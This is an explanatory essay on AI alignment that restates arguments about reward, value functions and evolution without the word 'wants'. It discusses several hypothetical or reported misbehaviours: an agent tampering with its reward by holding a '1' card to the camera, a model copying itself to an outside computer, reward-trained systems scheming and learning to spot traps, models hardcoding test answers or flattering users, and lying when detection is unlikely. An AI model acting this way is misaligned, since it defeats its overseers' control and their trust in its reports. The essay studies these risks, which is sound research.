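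A grader's scores can even pass on a preference that it isn't trying to pass on. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small language model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list by how probable it found the text, without reasoning. The judge was either told that it loved a certain animal, such as elephants, or trained beforehand to prefer it. The small model was trained only on its own lists, and the scores affected it only by changing its weights. Yet in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, it shifted towards the judge's animal, compared with a model whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% on average. The shift disappeared in the two versions where the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between the judges.

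The preference reached the learner through incidental biases in the judges' scoring, such as a slight bias towards larger or smaller numbers. When Kim and Choi changed "You love elephants" to "You hate elephants", and did the same for other animals, these biases largely stayed the same. They came mostly from the mention of the animal, so they are poor evidence that a judge was trying to make the learner share its tastes.

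## Restate alignment arguments without the word "wants"

AI alignment is the attempt to give AI systems the aims that their developers intend. Many arguments about it contain a sentence in which a brainstem, a reward function or evolution wants something. Most of these sentences are false if we take them literally, but the arguments may still be sound, because their conclusions may not depend on the word. We can find out in three steps:

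1. Name the subject. It may be a reward signal, a reward function, a reward circuit, a learning algorithm, a learner or a builder.
2. Replace "wants" with a description of what that subject does.
3. Check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, look for the extra premise that would make it follow, and ask what evidence would support that premise.

Without "wants", the sentence "the test script wants working programs, so it will mark down a program that only returns 1, 2, 3" becomes "the test script gives 1 to any program that passes its tests, so it will mark down a program that only returns 1, 2, 3". The conclusion no longer follows, and it is false if the script's only test checks for that list. The sentence "the engineers want working programs, so they will add more tests" can stay as it is, because engineers do want things.

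### Names that assume the answer

The advice is old. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to build, and gave UNDERSTAND and GOAL as examples. In the central passage, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott argues that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something.

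A program's name can strongly affect how people react to it, as happened with the early General Problem Solver. According to a passage quoted on C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, McDermott said the full name had once caused a lot of needless excitement, but "GPS" had become a colourless term for "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles".

Alex Turner similarly proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because in training, reward changes how the learner thinks. In his robot example, a person trains the robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. We naturally expect the robot to seize the button if we call it a "reward button", but it is much less obvious why it would seize a "cognition-updater button".

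Turner's name, "cognition-updater", isn't neutral either. It makes the button sound like something to avoid, just as "reward" makes it sound attractive. If we follow McDermott and call it the G0034 button, we have no expectations about it. We then have to ask the questions that matter, which are what the robot is aiming at and what it predicts pressing the button will do.

### The cortex outwits the brainstem

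A reader of an early essay by Steven Byrnes worried that a much stronger neocortex could deceive the older parts of the brain beneath it to get more reward or avoid being changed. Byrnes agreed that this would happen by default once the neocortex was clever enough. The same worry applies to a powerful AI system whose rewards come from a much simpler circuit.

Byrnes now says it is a mistake to treat the two parts of the brain as opponents. He gives the example of a person who thinks, "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem." The person's learned predictors turn this thought into a scorecard, as they do with any other thought. The Steering Subsystem applies its innate rules to the scorecard, and the result may well be strongly positive. If it is, the thought persists, and the person can act on it.

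Byrnes expects some readers to see this as the Learning Subsystem outwitting the Steering Subsystem, and tells them to imagine two interconnected gears in a single machine instead. Outwitting requires an opponent who is trying to stop you, but the Steering Subsystem only received a scorecard and sent the signal that its rules assign to that scorecard. The Learning Subsystem isn't an independent agent either, because it can't keep a thought going unless the Steering Subsystem sends a favorable signal in response.

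People may find the picture of two opponents convincing because it matches how some conflicts feel. Someone on hunger strike for freedom might say that their desire to eat comes from innate drives, while their desire for freedom comes from reason. Byrnes thinks both desires ultimately come from innate drives. Otherwise, he asks, why would the hunger striker care about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills? He also points to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward. If its reward function always returned 0, it would make random moves forever and never begin to pursue justice.

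But the two desires differ in how they affect planning. The desire for freedom may lead the hunger-striker to give away all the food in the house, whereas hunger rarely leads anyone to plan against their own principles. Byrnes's explanation is that thinking about yourself brings up thoughts of how you look to other people, and these trigger innate social responses such as pride. Any plan for managing yourself therefore tends to favour the desire you would be proud of.

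The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised a different objection. Stimulants make it easier for him to choose the nobler option, and alcohol makes it harder, which suggests that noble and less noble motives come from different places in the brain. Byrnes replied that the brainstem assigns a lower value to any plan that takes mental concentration, and lowers it further when the person is tired. Noble plans, such as studying, usually take more concentration. This explains the pattern without a second source of motives, but Byrnes admits that he doesn't know why evolution would have produced this penalty.

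Without the word "outwits", the argument is that a learner may alter its reward circuit if it thinks of doing so and the circuit responds to that thought with a positive signal. This is still alarming, because a more capable learner will think of more plans that evolution or the engineers never prepared the circuit for, and will be better at carrying them out. The circuit may also respond to a false prediction, if the learner is wrong about what altering the circuit will do.

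Without "wants," the argument no longer involves a struggle or implies that the solution is a more suspicious guard. If the circuit sends a positive signal for a plan to alter it, the fault is in its rules or its inputs. To support the restated argument, researchers would need to know what signals the circuit sends when such plans come up, and whether anything in the scorecard distinguishes those plans from harmless ones.

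### A system trained on reward must seek reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner quotes another standard text, in which the agent must look for the policy that brings the most reinforcement over the long run. These descriptions make it easy to conclude that a system trained on reward seeks reward by definition.

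"The agent" can mean either the learning algorithm or the model it trains. One commenter on Turner's essay avoids the phrase for this reason, and discusses separately what the algorithm optimises and what the trained model optimises. With the algorithm and the model named separately, the argument becomes "The algorithm adjusts the model in ways that tend to raise its reward, so the model tries to get reward." The first half is true by definition, but the second half is a prediction about what the adjustments will produce. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, and, as Turner argued about his robot, these may not be thoughts about reward.

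Even a learner that gets the highest possible reward throughout training might not care about reward. Another writer imagines aliens who train a captive human to predict alien text and perform brain surgery after every wrong answer. One day the captive notices that an instructor has left the answers in plain view, and from then on the captive's predictions are nearly perfect. The aliens are delighted, but the captive is only trying to avoid surgery and will stop predicting alien text at the first chance to escape.

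Some well-known warnings about reward don't rely on the definition. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and an AI agent receives it as reward. From the agent's experience, its reward could depend on what the box displays or on what the camera sees. The agent can find out which by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent's best plan is to keep the card there and stop anyone from removing it.

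This argument still holds without the word "wants", because Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that plans to get as much reward as possible. The same is true of Yoshua Bengio's warning that such an AI could do best by seizing control of its own reward. Restated, the claim is that if a learner chooses plans by the reward signal it predicts, and it can interfere with that signal, it will. The remaining question is whether training produces such learners.

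Redwood Research gives a better reason to expect reward-seeking models than the definition does. Seeking reward is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. A model that chose actions to get itself released to the public would first have to work out that high scores lead to release, while a model that chose actions to get high scores could skip that step. This makes reward-seeking plausible but not certain, since a model that chose actions to complete the task could skip the step too. Evidence has to come from experiments on trained models, such as those in which later checkpoints of o3 sided more often with their grader.

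### The learner fails to share the reward function's goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) divides alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means getting the criterion that training uses to select a model, such as reward, to match what the developers intend. If the selected model itself searches for plans that score well on an internal objective, that objective may differ from the training criterion. *Inner alignment* means getting the two to match.

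A reward function has a goal only in the sense that somebody may be using it to express one, although people often explain inner misalignment as the model failing to adopt the reward function's goal. In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that dividing alignment into outer and inner problems turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. In his view, developers need a model with good aims, and reward is a tool for producing it. The reward function doesn't have to capture all of the developers' goals, and the model doesn't have to aim for whatever the reward function measures.

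*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes inner misalignment without assuming that the reward function has a goal. It discusses learners that plan using a learned *value function*, which predicts how good each plan will be. Training fits these predictions to the rewards the learner has received, but they may be inaccurate for a plan unlike any it has tried.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses a highly addictive drug because the thought of taking it seems bad, even though the drug would trigger a large reward. Some people go further and interfere with their own reward circuits. For example, a person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

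We can use invented numbers to see why training doesn't correct the mismatch. If we ignore later rewards, the prediction error is the reward received minus the value predicted.

| Plan | Value the learner predicts | Reward if it carries out the plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | −5 | +10 | The learner never tries it, so there is no error and the prediction stays at −5 |
| Copy itself to an outside computer | +5 | −10 | The learner does it, and an error of −15 arrives afterwards |

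In the top row, the low prediction prevents the experience that would correct it. In the bottom row, the correction comes too late, after the copy has escaped. Byrnes makes this point about plans to escape and to edit the reward function.

The restated argument is that the learner's way of choosing plans may favour a plan that the reward function would score badly, and that the reward may come too late to change this. This is a serious problem, and it doesn't depend on the reward function wanting anything.

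It is wrong to assume that a mismatch between a learner's choices and its reward function is always a fault. The person who refuses the drug is better off for the mismatch, while the assistant that would have kept a woman packing forever matched its mistaken reward function perfectly. To tell whether a mismatch is good or bad, we have to compare the learner's choices with the wishes of the people involved as well as with the reward function.

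The restated argument also needs evidence that the learner uses something like a value function. Byrnes describes a design in which one part proposes plans and another evaluates them. A language model may do something equivalent, but researchers would have to show this, for example by finding an internal estimate that changes which plan the model picks. They would then need to find plans that this estimate and the reward function rank differently, preferably before anyone lets the model carry them out.

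### Humans betrayed evolution

The last argument is roughly as follows. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans became intelligent, invented contraception and pursued their own ends. So if we train an intelligent AI to do what we intend, it will turn against us too.

Evolution has no wishes, so people can't betray it. If we use "want" only for people, the first two sentences become: "Genes became more common when they helped their carriers leave descendants. The surviving genes built reward circuits that responded to things like sweet tastes and sex, and people who learned from those circuits came to want many things, few of which were descendants for their own sake." Sex and reproduction had gone together throughout our ancestors' history until contraception separated them.

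The human case still shows that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks it. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a pessimistic lesson from this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that even thorough training on a simple, exact criterion doesn't produce a system that pursues that criterion in new circumstances. Turner agrees that selecting for something is different from producing a system that seeks it, but draws the optimistic lesson that selecting for reward needn't produce AI systems that aim at reward.

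The conclusion about AI needs more support, because it isn't clear which part of AI training corresponds to evolution.

| In biology | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The engineers' choice of a reward function |
| Innate reward circuits | Part of the trained model | The reward function |
| A person's learned aims | Part of the trained model | The trained model's aims |

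In the middle column, the human case is an example of training going wrong. In the right-hand column, training happens within a person's lifetime, and we should ask how well people's aims match what their reward circuits respond to. The match is fairly close for food and warmth, but poor for someone on hunger strike. Neither column fits perfectly. For example, evolution could change people's aims only by changing the genes of later generations, while a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly, many thousands of times.

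Talk of betrayal hides another difference between human evolution and the training of language models. Selection can favour an aim only if some candidates already have it. Nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until very recently, so natural selection had no fitness-seeking humans to favour. A language model is trained on text about helpfulness, honesty and reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an aim at any of them. The human case is therefore equally weak evidence against the model acquiring the intended aim and against it coming to seek reward.

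What remains of the argument is that if two things always occur together in training, the system may learn to pursue either one, and we will find out which only when they occur separately. To predict what a particular AI system will do, researchers would have to list what accompanied reward in its training and then test the system in situations where those things occur separately, as researchers did with the coin-collecting program when they moved the coin.

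### In defence of the shorthand

Avoiding the word "wants" all the time would be tedious, and nobody does it. Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem a simple input-output machine, but in the same essay he writes that the brain keeps or discards thoughts based on whether the subsystem "likes" them. At one point he even describes it as telling itself that a prediction is nonsense. Readers lose no information, because he has already explained which signals he means.

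Shorthand like this summarizes many predictions in a few words. From "The Steering Subsystem likes thoughts of salt when the rat is short of sodium", we can predict that such thoughts will persist, that the rat will approach the cue and that its later predictions will change. A full description of the circuit would take pages, and most of its details wouldn't affect these predictions.

Biologists often talk this way. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an organism as an agent whose traits serve a goal and treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between designs. He finds the first more defensible, provided the organism has what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits work together towards a single overall goal. This condition can fail when, for example, some genes end up in more than half of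 an animal's sperm, often reducing its fertility. It would then be misleading to explain all the animal's traits by what it is trying to achieve, because some of its genes spread at the expense of the rest.

We can apply the same condition to AI. If a model helps users in one setting, flatters them in another and hardcodes test answers in a third, saying "the model wants a high score" is useful only if it predicts all three behaviors better than assuming a separate habit for each.

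Avoiding the shorthand can also hide something true. Researchers who develop reinforcement learning methods keep those that achieve high scores and abandon the rest. One critic of Turner's essay argues that these researchers are trying to build systems that maximise reward, whatever a single update does. He therefore predicts that Dreamer, a method built to score well on many different tasks, would produce an agent that seeks cheese in a maze more single-mindedly than one trained with a method chosen only because it was good enough for the experiment. Someone who thought only about individual updates might miss this prediction.

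Mitchell isn't satisfied by the defence that everyone knows such terms are shorthand. She quotes the lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo, who said that AlphaGo only "thought it would win" towards the end of a match. The researchers know that AlphaGo doesn't think as people do, but the public may not, and she thinks the words can unconsciously influence experts too. Turner is an example. He wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and says he still believed, at the time, that trained agents aim to maximise reward.

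The word "wants" is safe shorthand when the speaker could replace it on request and is predicting what a mechanism will do in conditions where its usual behaviour is already known. It is unsafe for predicting what the mechanism would do if that behaviour stopped working, because a goal-directed system and an input-output mechanism would then act differently.

| Shorthand | A safe use | An unsafe use |
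|---|---|---|
| "The brainstem likes the thought of food" | The thought will tend to persist in a hungry animal | If the thought stops leading to eating, the brainstem will try something else |
| "The reward function wants the tests to pass" | Training will make passing programs more common | The reward function will penalise programs that pass by cheating |
| "Evolution wanted us to like sugar" | Our ancestors who liked sugar left more descendants | Liking sugar must still be good for us |

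"The model wants a high score" doesn't belong in the table because it may be literally true. If it is, the unsafe use becomes a reasonable prediction that we should test.

### What this changes for people who design reward functions

A reward function can greatly affect what a program learns to do even if the function itself has no goals. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. It becomes superb at Reversi when the reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If we swap the two numbers, the same program becomes superb at losing. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically devote a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

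Suppose a designer says, "I want a reward function that wants the AI to be honest", and writes one that gives a negative reward for lying. The function can respond only to detected lies. Byrnes points out that "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" sound like very different policies but are the same function.

We can see what this function favours by adding some numbers. Suppose a lie that nobody catches earns the learner 1 more than the truth would, a lie that somebody catches costs it 5, and the probability of being caught is *p*. The expected gain from lying is

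(1 − p) × 1 − p × 5 = 1 − 6p

This is positive whenever *p* is below 1/6, so the learner does best if it lies when the risk is less than about 17% and tells the truth otherwise. If the designer raises the penalty from 5 to 50, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. A penalty alone can't remove the advantage of lies that are almost sure to go unnoticed. The designer would also have to catch more lies, or stop undetected lies from earning more than the truth.

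Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, builds a much stronger conclusion on this. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the learner's visible behavior and the state of the world, as almost all reward functions in AI do. He argues that powerful systems trained with such reward functions will end up pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave unseen. His main concern is a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain does, but he thinks the argument would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

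Developers could respond by setting traps, giving the AI what looks like a safe opportunity to break the rules and penalising it for taking the opportunity. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the AI pursues, and expects it to learn to recognise traps instead. A prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished several times will still escape if a riot leaves the gate open and a bus waiting outside. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone concludes only that this particular scone was bad.

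The prisoner, however, already had strong reasons to want freedom before the first punishment. A model's tendency to break rules may be weak and recent, and a penalty could weaken it as well as make the model better at predicting when it will be caught. The size of each effect depends on the learner and can't be determined from the reward function alone. Developers could measure these effects by training a model on traps and then testing it when it is confident that nobody is checking.

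If the problem is what the reward function can detect, one remedy is to give it better inputs. *Reward Function Design* illustrates this with a spider. Evolution could build a circuit that sends a negative signal when a big spider is in view, but it couldn't build a direct detector for a spider that is nearby but out of sight. With only the first detector, people would learn that they can solve the problem by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by feeding learned predictions into the reward circuit. Knowing that a spider is near involves many of the same concepts as seeing one, so it triggers the signal too.

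For an AI, the equivalent would be a reward function that depends partly on what the learner is thinking, so that it could respond to an intention to deceive as well as to a discovered lie. Byrnes thinks that human kindness and norm-following depend on rewards of this sort. He also warns that such a reward function isn't necessarily safe. For example, a reward for satisfying curiosity also depends on the learner's internal state, and he thinks it makes alignment harder.

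Byrnes has since asked which human rewards would be worth copying, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) concentrates on two. *Sympathy Reward* is positive when you think someone you like is feeling good. *Approval Reward* is positive when you think someone you admire is feeling good about you. It would be incomplete to describe the first as wanting people to be happy and the second as wanting the AI to be honest.

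Byrnes asks what Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would each train a powerful AI to do. He expects Sympathy Reward on its own to produce a system that maximises pleasure regardless of anything else, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward might counteract this by making the AI take pride in respecting people's wishes. But suppose the AI gets reward when a man called Hugh approves of it. Hugh shows approval on every one of those occasions, but the AI is honest on only some of them. Byrnes thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how the AI comes across predicts Hugh's immediate reaction.

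He tentatively prefers a less direct route. An AI that found confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in being like them. He thinks he may have come to care so much about honesty this way himself, though he concedes that nobody who understood algorithms but not humans would propose such a convoluted scheme. To test it, researchers would have to train a system this way and check whether it stays honest when a lie would impress Hugh more.
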